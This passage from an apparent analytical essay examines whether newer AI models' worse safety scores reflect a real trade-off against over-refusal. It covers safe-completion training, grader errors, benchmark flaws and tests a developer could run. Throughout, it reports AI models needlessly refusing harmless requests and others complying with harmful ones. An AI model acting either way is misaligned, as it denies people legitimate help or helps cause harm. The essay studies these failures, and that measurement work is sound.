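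Safe-completion training instead asks how much harm the answer could do. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response, which are a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, and multiplies the two:

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks for detailed instructions for something dangerous, and training multiplies each answer's helpfulness score by its safety score. With invented numbers, a complete recipe might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a slightly unsafe answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a general explanation that points to official safety standards 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model learns to give as much help as it can before the safety score starts to fall. If training added the two scores instead, the recipe would get 1.0,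 nearly as much as the refusal's 1.1.

This eases the problem of overlapping requests. When an honest user and a dishonest one send the same request, the model can give both an answer that is useful to the honest user but of little use to the dishonest one.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Whether the model should answer now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than on whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. A broad overview of car thieves' methods is therefore acceptable, but the model should still refuse a user who states an intention to do harm.

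Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment with two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe-completions but which differed from o3 in many other respects. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. An AI grader marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

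| Intent of the prompt | Controlled experiment: safety | Controlled experiment: helpfulness of safe answers | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

The unsafe answers that remained were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled experiment on the same prompts, safe-completions matched refusal training on safety and raised helpfulness by about half a point. The one exception to the general pattern was malicious requests for illicit help, where the safe-completion version did slightly worse on safety than the refusal-trained one, though Yuan and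 colleagues thought the additional failures were probably less severe.

The helpfulness ratings make the method look somewhat better than it is. The scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score, so a model that adds safety advice to its refusals gains a point without answering anything more. The average also leaves out unsafe answers. In the firework example, o3 gave the full technical details and GPT-5 withheld them. An honest pyrotechnician would get less help from GPT-5, but that loss wouldn't lower GPT-5's average.

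A comparison by human reviewers avoids the second problem, because they judged pairs of answers whether or not either answer was safe. They also didn't see OpenAI's policy, so a looser policy couldn't improve the safety ratings by itself. In the controlled experiment, which used 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that the better curve came from the training method, since the two models were otherwise trained the same way. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal, because answering a malicious prompt more helpfully is different from answering a harmless one.

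Safe-completions also do not guarantee better scores in every category. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits them with significant gains on illicit requests for GPT-5's fast model, but the same model scored significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation.

### Whether safety fell can depend on the comparison

Other teams have since reduced both errors on smaller models. The training method in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) ranked first or joint first in 13 of 15 tests of over-refusal. On one version of Google's Gemma, it also raised the score on a test of harmful requests from 0.90 to 0.97 (higher is better).

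*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a particularly large gain on a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Needless refusals fell from 10.84% to 0.40%, and the model complied with 9.55% of the requests in one test of harmful code. Without one component of the training, needless refusals were still low, at 1.61%, but the model complied with 84.27% of the harmful requests. Someone who saw only that second result might have concluded that a coding model can't have few needless refusals and still be safe.

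In *OPIUM* (2026), safety fell or rose depending on the starting point. The experiment began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a refusal direction to its activations, much as Joad and colleagues did. It then replaced that direction with one optimized to leave harmless requests alone:

| | Harmless requests answered in full | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3% | 32.5% |
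| Standard refusal direction | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Optimized direction | 61.3% | 27.5% |

The optimized version was both safer and more helpful than the original model. It also helped with more harmless requests than the version using the standard refusal direction, but it gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. If a company had already released the standard version, its users would find the optimized one less safe, even though it improved on the original.

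A favourable baseline can also make a safety method look better than it is. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports a method that raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered in full from 24.0% to 35.6% on one small model, with comparable safety. But the 24.0% came from a version that had already had standard safety training. The original models had answered most such prompts, so the new method recovered only part of the loss caused by safety training.

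Cruder methods still seem to make models safer by making them refuse more, even when requests are harmless. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on adversarial prompts reduced harmful answers from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked like attacks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two published safety methods for reasoning models. Both made the model refuse every harmful request that it found stated directly in a long text, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with one and 41.2% with the other.

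A method that improves the trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals may not remove it. Xue and colleagues trained models on the harmless parts of harmful prompts. This cut harmful answers on one test from 84.55% to 9.70% and caused far fewer needless refusals than other training data did. But when they used harmless examples that resembled the harmful prompts less closely, harmful answers tended to fall further and needless refusals tended to rise.

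### Better instruction-following need not cost safety either

Training a model to follow ordinary instructions can weaken its refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained seven chat models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. All 21 lightweight training runs weakened refusal, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. The models' activations still contained information about which requests were harmful, so the training had mainly disrupted how that information affected their responses.

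This makes the trade-off explanation plausible, since work on instruction-following can cause harmful answers, but it doesn't show that the loss is inevitable. Training on narrower tasks, such as school mathematics, mostly left refusals intact. Harmful compliance also varied by chance. Runs that used the same model and data but different random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples, differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. If a developer gets an unlucky run, the extra harmful answers don't come with any improvement elsewhere, and another run might avoid many of them.

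Leaving out a few training examples can also cause most of a safety loss. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. An agent trained only to complete tasks succeeded at 49.0% of them and avoided 6.7% of attacks. An agent trained for the same number of steps, but with examples of refusal and careful handling of risks added, succeeded at 49.7% of tasks and avoided 66.3% of attacks. Removing only the 81 examples of explicit refusal reduced attack avoidance to 13.0%. The study did not measure over-refusal, so the safer agent may still have refused some harmless requests.

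xAI, the developer of Grok, has used the instruction-following version of the explanation. In an automated audit in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), cooperation with misuse in chat fell from 0.33 for Grok 4.1 to 0.14. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, cooperation rose from 0.20 to 0.32. xAI called this a "side effect" of following system prompts better, though it published no instruction-following score beside it. The account may well be right about how the regression arose. But a model can obey a business's instructions about tone and subject while ignoring an instruction to assist with fraud, so better obedience in general doesn't require more obedience of that kind.

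### A better method may be out of reach

A developer can fairly reply that outsiders are comparing its model with one it had no way to build. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) best supports this reply. Across all the training configurations tested, gains in safety came with proportional losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and no agent was clearly better on both. An agent could score well on both simply by gathering information and offering the user clear options before acting, and some models in the training data did so. Yet even training for both aims at once produced an agent with the same trade-off. The existence of a better model is therefore weak evidence that a particular team knew how to train one.

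Better methods also take money and time. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) reduced both unsafe answers and over-refusal, with little damage to instruction-following, by training a second model to give the first one feedback. The second model intervened on only 6.7% of general prompts, which limits the delay, but the developer still has to train and run it. Deliberative alignment needs a model that reasons before it answers, so it is a poor fit for a product whose selling point is speed.

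OpenAI published safe-completions two months after Google reported Gemini 2.5 Flash's regressions, and it called improving safety and helpfulness together a "core research challenge". Later Gemini models improved on both, but that doesn't establish that Google could have done the same in June 2025. Publishing a method also doesn't mean other developers can immediately get the same results. By April 2026, xAI was using techniques similar to deliberative alignment and, in some domains, safe-completions, but Grok 4.20 still became easier to misuse through its system prompt.

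A trade-off can be real for one team at one time even though it isn't inevitable. A developer that gives this explanation is then claiming that it preferred this result to the others it could have reached by its release date with the methods and budget it had. The developer also chose that date. A company can often keep the old model in service while it repairs the training data or tries another run, though its users then wait longer for the new model's improvements. If six more weeks would have removed most of the extra harmful answers, the company accepted them in order to release earlier, since refusals would have fallen anyway.

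## Could the worse score come from the measurement?

A safety score can get worse without the new model giving more harmful answers, in which case there is neither a trade-off nor an outright loss of safety. The grader may have misjudged the answers, or the difference may be due to chance. Over-refusal scores can be wrong for the same reasons, so the claimed improvement needs as much checking as the decline in safety.

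### A grader can penalize a model for answering more

Graders have trouble with answers that discuss a dangerous subject without helping anyone do harm. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared an AI grader's verdicts with human judgments on 500 answers. Humans considered 314 of the answers safe, but the grader flagged 43 of those as unsafe. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous or a suggestion of what the user could do instead. The grader missed only 3 of the 186 answers that humans considered unsafe.

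A grader therefore has two error rates to measure. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of acceptable answers that it flags, which was 13.7% here. Its detection rate, s, is the share of violations that it flags, which was 98.4%. If the true violation rate is v, the grader will on average report

reported rate = s × v + f × (1 − v)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction that solves this equation for the true rate:

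v = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

With the error rates from *SARSteer*, a reported violation rate of 20% would mean a true rate of only 7.4%.

If f and s were the same for both models, grader error could not create a regression between them. It would make a real difference look smaller, because the reported difference is the true one multiplied by s − f. The problem arises when the new model's acceptable answers are of a kind that the grader finds harder to judge. Suppose that a grader catches every violation, never flags a refusal, and flags 10% of safe answers that go into detail. Two models then receive the same 1,000 harmful prompts:

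| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 800 | 500 |
| Safe, detailed answers | 180 | 480 |
| Violations | 20 | 20 |
| Answers the grader flags | 38 | 68 |
| Reported violation rate | 3.8% | 6.8% |

The grader treats both models alike, and neither is more harmful than the other. The reported harm rate still rises by 3 points because the new model answers more often. The developer would see fewer refusals and a worse harm score, as it would with a real trade-off, and could end up justifying an increase in harm that didn't happen.

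The correction fails here if the developer measured the false-alarm rate, f, on the old model's answers. The old model's rate was 18 in 980, or 1.8%, because most of its acceptable answers were refusals. The new model's is 48 in 980, or 4.9%. With the old figure, the formula gives the new model a violation rate of 5.1%, when the true rate is 2%. Developers therefore have to check the grader separately for each model, which takes many human labels. Even the 314 safe answers in *SARSteer* are only enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 4 percentage points either way.

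Error rates also depend on the grader and the subject. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26% of harmless conversations with AI companions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, in Fanar's case by as much as 20 to one. Graders in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) were better at recognizing explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A developer that blames its grader should therefore have evidence of that grader's errors in the category where the score fell.

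In an extreme case, a grader made safe models look as if they had almost no safeguards. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) recorded refusal rates of at most 1% for two Claude models on the dangerous requests in SimpleSafetyTests. The models had directed users to sources of support without formally refusing, which the grader counted as engaging with the request. The paper attributed the low rates to the grader "rather than a safety regression".

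### Reviewing only flagged answers can't find missed harms

The obvious way to check a grader is to reread the answers it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did this after testing four models with several methods of getting round their refusals. One AI grader picked out the answers that appeared harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. They did not label the other answers because that would have used up the budget, mostly on obvious refusals. The human labels showed that graders often performed little better than chance on this difficult material, and that many reported attack successes were false alarms.

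Such a review can only lower the measured violation rate, because it never finds harmful answers that the grader passed. In the example above, reviewers of the new model's 68 flagged answers would clear 48 and confirm 20 violations, a rate of 2%. If the grader had also missed 30 harmful answers among the 932 that nobody reread, the true rate would be 5%.

Spot checks of the remaining answers help, but a small one can't rule out harmful answers. If reviewers drew 100 of the 932 at random and found nothing harmful, the rest could still include more than 25 harmful answers, because a clean sample of 100 is consistent with a harmful-answer rate of up to about 3%.

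Reviewers also have to check both models the same way. If a developer removed false alarms only from the new model's results, it would compare a corrected 2% with an uncorrected 3.8% for the old model and report an improvement that never happened. Google's manual review of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses would be more informative if readers knew whether it covered unflagged answers and the older model.

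*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a better check. A human labelled 185 safe and unsafe answers, with extra unsafe ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Hiding the verdicts matters because a reviewer who knows the grader marked an answer unsafe, and hopes the grader was wrong, may read the answer more generously. The human and the grader agreed closely on whether an answer was unsafe (κ = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A grader from a different company also rescored 250 answers.

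### Small differences need large tests

Even with a perfect grader, one of two equally safe models will usually score a little lower because of the particular prompts in the test. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A test's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists, and researchers often aim for 80%.

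Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of prompts this takes. If the models pass shares p₁ and p₂ of the prompts, and their results are unrelated, each model needs

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For scores of 97% and 95%, the term in square brackets is 0.0766 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so N is about 1,500. The difference is worth detecting because violations rise by two-thirds, from 3% to 5%. A test with 300 prompts would find it significant only about 24% of the time.

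Giving both models the same prompts lowers N, because they tend to fail on the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, N falls to about 770. Kotawala found a median reduction of just over half across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. But this requires comparing the models prompt by prompt, which outsiders can't do when a system card gives only two averages. Similar prompts also add less information. When Kotawala allowed for similarity between questions on the same subject, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard couldn't be reliably told apart, up from four. A test with 1,500 variations on 50 scenarios therefore provides less information than one with 1,500 unrelated prompts.

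A developer that says a fall in a safety score has low statistical significance, as OpenAI has, can fairly claim that the test did not rule out luck, but not that the new model is as safe as the old one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about tests of video understanding, where a finding of no significant difference on 200 questions "establishes very little".

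To show that two models are about equally safe, a developer needs an equivalence test. The developer chooses a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and checks whether the plausible range of differences between the models' scores fits inside it. If both models truly pass 95% of prompts, the method in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) would require about 2,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 2 points. About 860 would be enough if both models answered the same prompts and their results differed on only 4% of them.

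Testing many categories makes statistical significance harder to interpret. If a developer tests an unchanged model in 16 independent categories, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one score will fall significantly by luck. But small falls can also be strong evidence when taken together. If scores fell in 12 of 14 categories, none of them significantly, the developer could dismiss each fall as noise, even though luck would produce that many falls less than 1% of the time.

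### When the test itself has changed

Harder prompts can make a better model look worse. Suppose the old model scored 0.97 in last year's system card but would score only 0.90 on the new prompts. A successor that scores 0.93 is an improvement, but readers can tell only if the developer still has the old model in its original form and runs it on the new prompts too.

New prompts can also change which model ranks higher. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared rankings on fixed tests with rankings on newly generated ones. Only three models kept their places, and models moved by an average of 2.65 places. If a regression appears on one set of prompts but not on another of the same kind, it may be due more to the prompts than to the model.

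Tests built from older models' failures, like OpenAI's main set, have a more predictable bias, which favours the new model. If an old and a new model each handle 5% of all prompts badly, but not the same 5%, the old model will fail almost everything on a test made up of its own failures, while the new one will fail about 5%. The test mostly leaves out the new model's own weaknesses. A regression on such a test is therefore harder to dismiss than one on a neutral test, unless the developer has already retrained the old model on those failures.

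### What "not egregious" could mean

A developer that calls violations mild could mean that the model only partly complied, or that it fully complied with a request that could do little damage. The developer could also mean that the answer broke the wording of the policy but contained only information a user could easily find elsewhere.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-level scale that separates the first case from the others. The levels are explicit refusal (1), indirect refusal (2), partial compliance with significant caveats (3), compliance with reservations (4) and full compliance (5). The study counted level 3 and above as harmful. But the scale measures how far the model complied, not how much harm could follow, and even instructions that wouldn't work could reach level 5. A complete rude poem would score higher than half a recipe for a poison. To support a claim that violations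 are mild, a developer would need a second scale for possible harm, like the risk levels OpenAI used for GPT-5's answers about biological weapons.

It would also need to publish the results for both models. In this invented example, two possible successors have the same violation rate on 1,000 prompts:

| | Old model | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild violations | 28 | 49 | 44 |
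| Serious violations | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Violation rate | 3% | 5% | 5% |

Either successor's developer could truthfully say that the great majority of violations were not egregious, even though successor B gave three times as many serious answers as the old model and successor A gave fewer. Serious violations are rare enough that even the rise from two to six could be chance, so a developer may need a larger test to find out whether they have become more common.

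### XSTest and OR-Bench have faults of their own

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, with 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. One is a question about the best way to gut a fish. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts with small changes, for example about killing a person instead of a Python process. Two people labelled each answer as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and agreed on at least 93.8% of answers for every model.

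A single type of prompt can account for most of a model's measured over-refusal. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the safe prompts, and 13 of those asked for private details about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. A developer could have removed most of GPT-4's measured over-refusal by fixing only its response to such prompts, with little benefit to most users.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues used AI models to build the much larger OR-Bench (2024). One model wrote toxic prompts and rewrote each as five borderline ones, and three others voted on which were safe. This produced 80,000 supposedly safe prompts in ten categories, plus 600 toxic ones. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of the supposedly safe prompts, chosen because several leading models refused them.

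This selection exaggerates how often the older models refuse compared with newer ones, for the same reason that a harm test built from old failures makes the older models look more harmful. It may also concentrate labelling mistakes, because models are more likely to refuse prompts that really are toxic. The voting models labelled as safe 16% of the prompts that experts labelled toxic, which Cui and colleagues estimated would leave about 1.8% of the full set mislabelled. If a toxic prompt were ten times as likely as a safe one to enter the hard subset, about 15% of the subset would be toxic. A new model that answered those prompts would get a better over-refusal score for giving harmful answers.

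XSTest has little room left to show improvement, because current models refuse almost none of its safe prompts. Even a model that refuses none of 250 prompts could have a true refusal rate of up to 1.5% by the Wilson method, which *RefusalBench* (2026) uses because it remains reliable near 0% and 100%.

An unchanged XSTest score therefore doesn't disprove a developer's claim to have reduced over-refusal, but the test can no longer support the claim either. XSTest scores also don't predict results on newer tests well. In *SSP-Bench*, they had no clear relation to models' over-refusal on freshly generated prompts (τ = −0.163). OR-Bench, despite its faults, leaves more room than XSTest to measure a change. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that six current models refused between 6.2% and 32.8% of OR-Bench's hard prompts.

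### A harm detector can't measure over-refusal

A refusal contains nothing harmful, so a tool that looks for harmful content will pass it even when the question was innocent. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* with a version of Google's Gemma 2 they had trained on safety examples. A search for typical refusal phrases found that the model refused 36.0% of XSTest's safe prompts. With Llama Guard 3, which detects harmful content, the measured rate was 0.0%. Developers therefore need separate tools to measure harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, and have no reason to expect the tools' errors to cancel out.

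Searching for phrases is unreliable too. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a search for stock openings found refusals in 53.5% of one model's answers to unsafe prompts, while a trained classifier found them in 97.5%. The errors can also run in opposite directions for different models. Across all the prompts in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from two AI graders, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the search gave a rate of 7.0%, compared with the graders' 11.5%, because that model refused in a more conversational way. A change in refusal style alone could therefore look like a fall in over-refusal.

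### Sometimes the refusal is the harmful answer

Most harm tests count a refusal as safe. That is a mistake when someone discloses suicidal thoughts without asking for anything dangerous, because a refusal can leave them without support. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social-media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One of them, Phi-4-mini, refused or failed to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the dataset. An AI grader also checked every answer against 29 possible risks, including inattention to what the person had said and inaccurate information.

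When Llama 3.1 8B received labels describing the suicidal themes in Reddit posts, its refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of answers with at least one flagged risk rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. When models received both the labels and a response protocol developed with clinicians, those that had refused most refused less, and only 1.9% to 3.3% of answers to the Reddit posts had a flagged risk. The checklist used to flag risks doesn't measure how the answers would have affected the people who wrote the posts, but these results show that neither a high nor a low refusal rate is a reliable sign of safety here.

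Requests related to eating disorders call for the opposite caution. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a specialist clinician reviewed 268 answers from three small models. The clinician judged every full refusal safe but considered much of the advice unsafe, including some that followed a warning. When a user who mentioned no disorder asked for something highly restrictive, such as a day's meals on at most 1,000 calories, 71.4% of each model's answers containing advice were unsafe. An over-refusal test could include such a request as harmless and reward a model for answering it. A grader that treats every refusal as safe would have agreed with the clinician about the refusals in this study, but it would be wrong when a model turns away someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts.

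## How can the trade-off explanation be tested?

If a model gives more harmful answers because it refuses less, the extra harmful answers should appear in certain topics, on certain requests and in limited numbers. Of the seven tests below, test 1 checks whether anything improved, tests 2 to 6 check whether the same change caused both the improvement and the worse safety score, and test 7 checks whether the developer chose to accept the worse score. None of them can show that the trade-off was worth making.

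All seven use the same invented example. A developer replaces model P with model Q and explains that it relaxed refusals on medicine and fiction. It tests both models on four topics, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests per topic, so the differences below are unlikely to be due to chance. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Topic | Harmful answers to harmful requests, P | Harmful answers to harmful requests, Q | Harmless requests refused, P | Harmless requests refused, Q |
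|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5% | 9% | 12% | 4% |
| Fiction | 6% | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| Fraud | 4% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| All four | 4.25% | 7.5% | 8% | 4.5% |

### 1. Over-refusal fell on the same topics

If the trade-off explanation is right, the new model should refuse fewer harmless requests on the same topics where it gives more harmful answers. The topics have to match because, if a model stops refusing questions about kitchen knives and starts helping fraudsters, there is no obvious link between the two changes. Model Q passes this test in medicine and fiction but fails it in fraud, where harmful answers doubled and over-refusal stayed at 5%.

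The developer can run this test on its own prompts and publish both rates by topic. Outsiders can send matched requests to both models while the developer still offers the old one. For many models, some answers are already public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page covers 81 models' answers to 400 harmful requests, and the lab has released the same kind of data for 450 safe and unsafe prompts by Röttger and colleagues. The lab lists both tests as saturated, though, so they are more useful for studying older models than for judging a new release.

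A model can wrongly pass the test if the grader counts vague replies as answers, or wrongly fail it if the harmless prompts are so easy that the old model already answered nearly all of them. When the claimed benefit is better instruction-following, over-refusal may not change at all, so the developer should show that the new model follows instructions better on harmless requests alone.

### 2. Harmful answers rose no more than the old curve predicts

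Model P's rates of harmful answers and over-refusals give a trade-off curve, which predicts how many harmful answers P would give at Q's over-refusal rate. If Q gives more than that, a higher threshold for refusing can't explain the whole increase.

With all four topics combined, the old curve predicts harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful requests, and Q's rate is 7.5%. The two figures are close because better discrimination in medicine and fiction offsets a loss in fraud. In medicine and fiction the curve predicts about 14%, and Q's rates are lower, at 9% and 11%. In fraud, where over-refusal didn't change, the curve predicts 4%, and Q's rate is 8%. Someone who saw just the averages would conclude that the developer had changed only the threshold.

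Combining topics can therefore produce a false pass, and a wrong assumption about the curve's shape can produce a false fail. It is safer to measure several points on the curve by running the old model with a series of system prompts, from permissive to strict, and recording both rates under each. Gupta and Tanwisuth say the curves in their own study came from a formula rather than from measurements like these. An outsider with API access could take the measurements, though system prompts may reach only part of the curve.

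### 3. Harm rose only where the developer relaxed refusals

If the developer made the model more willing to discuss medicine, its harmful answers about medicine may increase, but it has no obvious reason to help more with fraud. Of the 130 extra harmful answers that Q gave, 90 were about medicine or fiction and 40 were about fraud. The trade-off explanation does not account for those 40, nearly a third of the total.

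Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their 11 refusal directions had much the same effect, which suggests that refusals are connected inside the model. A change aimed at medicine could therefore easily spread to other topics. But if it had spread to fraud as a threshold shift, Q would also have refused fewer harmless questions about fraud. Harmful answers outside the relaxed topics are consistent with a trade-off only when over-refusal falls there too. Without checking over-refusal on those topics, the test would wrongly fail a model whose threshold had moved more widely than the developer intended.

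Only the developer knows which topics it meant to relax restrictions on. If it names them after seeing the scores, or names something as broad as "sensitive content", the test becomes impossible to fail. Outsiders can run the test properly once they have a specific list that predates the results. Even then, safety scores on unlisted topics may occasionally get slightly worse by chance, especially if the developer reports many topics.

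### 4. The new violations cluster on borderline requests

When a developer raises the threshold for refusing, the model starts answering requests that the old model only just refused. It should still refuse blatantly harmful requests. If many of the new violations are answers to such requests, something other than the threshold has probably changed.

Someone has to decide which requests are borderline, preferably before seeing any answers, and developers' published rules can help. OpenAI (2025) gives paired examples in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In one pair, the model should answer a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but refuse a user who wants help building the bomb and asks for the volume in order to buy enough explosives. The formula is the same, so the stated intent makes the difference.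 Answering the second user would clearly break the rules, but it wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since anyone can look up the volume of a sphere.

Suppose reviewers had labelled half of the harmful requests in each of model Q's topics as borderline. In medicine and fiction, 81 of the 90 extra harmful answers were to borderline requests, as the trade-off explanation predicts. In fraud, only 10 of the 40 extra harmful answers were to borderline requests.

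The proportion of borderline requests in the test matters, because if it were 90%, 81 out of 90 would be no more than would be expected by chance. Disguised requests can cause the opposite error. A reviewer who knows that a request for a bedtime story is meant to extract a poison recipe will label it plainly harmful, although its text may give the model few signs of harm.

An outsider can test the explanation without human judgements of how suspicious each request looks, by sending each harmful request to the old model 50 times. A request that the model refused 30 times is close to its threshold for refusing, while one that it refused every time is probably well beyond it. If the explanation is right, most of the new model's extra harmful answers should come from requests that the old model refused only some of the time. Outsiders can run this test with their own prompts, but to explain the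 developer's published score they need the developer's results for each request.

### 5. Moving the threshold back restores the old scores

If the developer only raised the model's threshold for refusing, lowering it again should return both error rates, for harmful answers and for refusals of harmless requests, to roughly their old values. Someone can lower it by giving the new model a more cautious system prompt, or the developer can retrain the model with more examples of refusals. The test must measure both rates because almost any model could regain its old score on harmful answers by refusing enough requests.

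Suppose the developer retrains Q until it again refuses 12% of harmless medical requests and 10% of those about fiction. If Q's discrimination stays the same, its harmful answers fall to about 3% and 4.5%, both lower than P's rates. For fraud, Q would have to refuse about 10% of harmless requests, twice as many as P did, to get harmful answers back down to 4%, so moving its threshold can't restore both of P's scores.

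Outsiders can run the system-prompt version of the test, but a prompt may not shift the model's threshold, c, far enough. When Gupta and Tanwisuth replaced vague instructions with explicit ones that also told the model what to do when unsure, the average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36. The difference in c between their answering and refusing prompts was 0.25. Taking Q's over-refusal in medicine from 4% back to 12% requires a shift of about 0.58, and a prompt could easily fall short of that even if the trade-off explanation were true.

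Retraining can move the threshold further, but the added examples might also teach the model to recognize harm it had been missing. The old scores would then return because the developer had repaired the damage, and the model would wrongly pass. A better test would be to train two versions that differ only in the data intended to reduce refusals, and repeat each run to allow for chance. If harmful answers rise only when that data is present, the data caused the rise. Only the developer can run this test on a proprietary model, because it requires the training data and an earlier copy of the model.

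### 6. Unrelated weaknesses did not grow

Making a model more willing to answer medical questions shouldn't make its safety training less effective in Swahili, or make it worse at tracking a user's stated plans over a long conversation. If such weaknesses grew, the developer may have damaged the model's safety in ways unrelated to over-refusal.

A trade-off can still produce some increase, however. An adversarial prompt disguises a harmful request so that it looks less suspicious, and a higher threshold for refusal will let more of these through. The same applies in any language where the model has more trouble recognizing harm. A tester who expects no increase will therefore wrongly fail some models. A fair test compares the increase with what the old curve predicts for the same setting, so the tester also needs harmless requests in Swahili and harmless long conversations.

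In long conversations, Q's harmful answers about medicine and fiction rise no more than they did in single messages. Harmful answers about fraud rise from 6% to 20%, while refusals in harmless long conversations about fraud stay the same. The developer could now investigate, for example, whether it dropped training examples in which a scam becomes apparent only after many messages.

Outsiders can run this test with API access and enough prompts. Its main limitation is that they can check only for the weaknesses they think of. A model that passes in Swahili and in long conversations could still have become much worse in Hindi.

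### 7. The developer wrote the change down beforehand

If the developer chose to accept more harmful answers, there should be a record of the decision from before it saw the results. The most useful records, such as training plans and release reviews, are usually internal. Outsiders can consult published behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that publishing such a document lets people judge whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake.

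A specification is good evidence only if it is precise enough to rule something out. The October 2025 version barred erotica outside contexts such as science and art, but OpenAI added that it was exploring ways to allow it in age-appropriate settings. The same version barred hateful content about protected groups, and neither users nor businesses could override that rule. If a later model wrote more erotica, this text would give some support to the claim that OpenAI wanted the change, though OpenAI had not yet changed the rule. The text would not support the same claim about an increase in hateful content. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm. That is a written reason to refuse fewer political questions, but not a statement that OpenAI would accept more harmful answers in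 return.

The October 2026 version of the Model Spec is less helpful on this point. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it is meant to help models use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organize the document as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI could cite faithfulness to explain why a model answers more requests and harm minimization to explain why it answers fewer, so we can't predict either from the values alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and businesses can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

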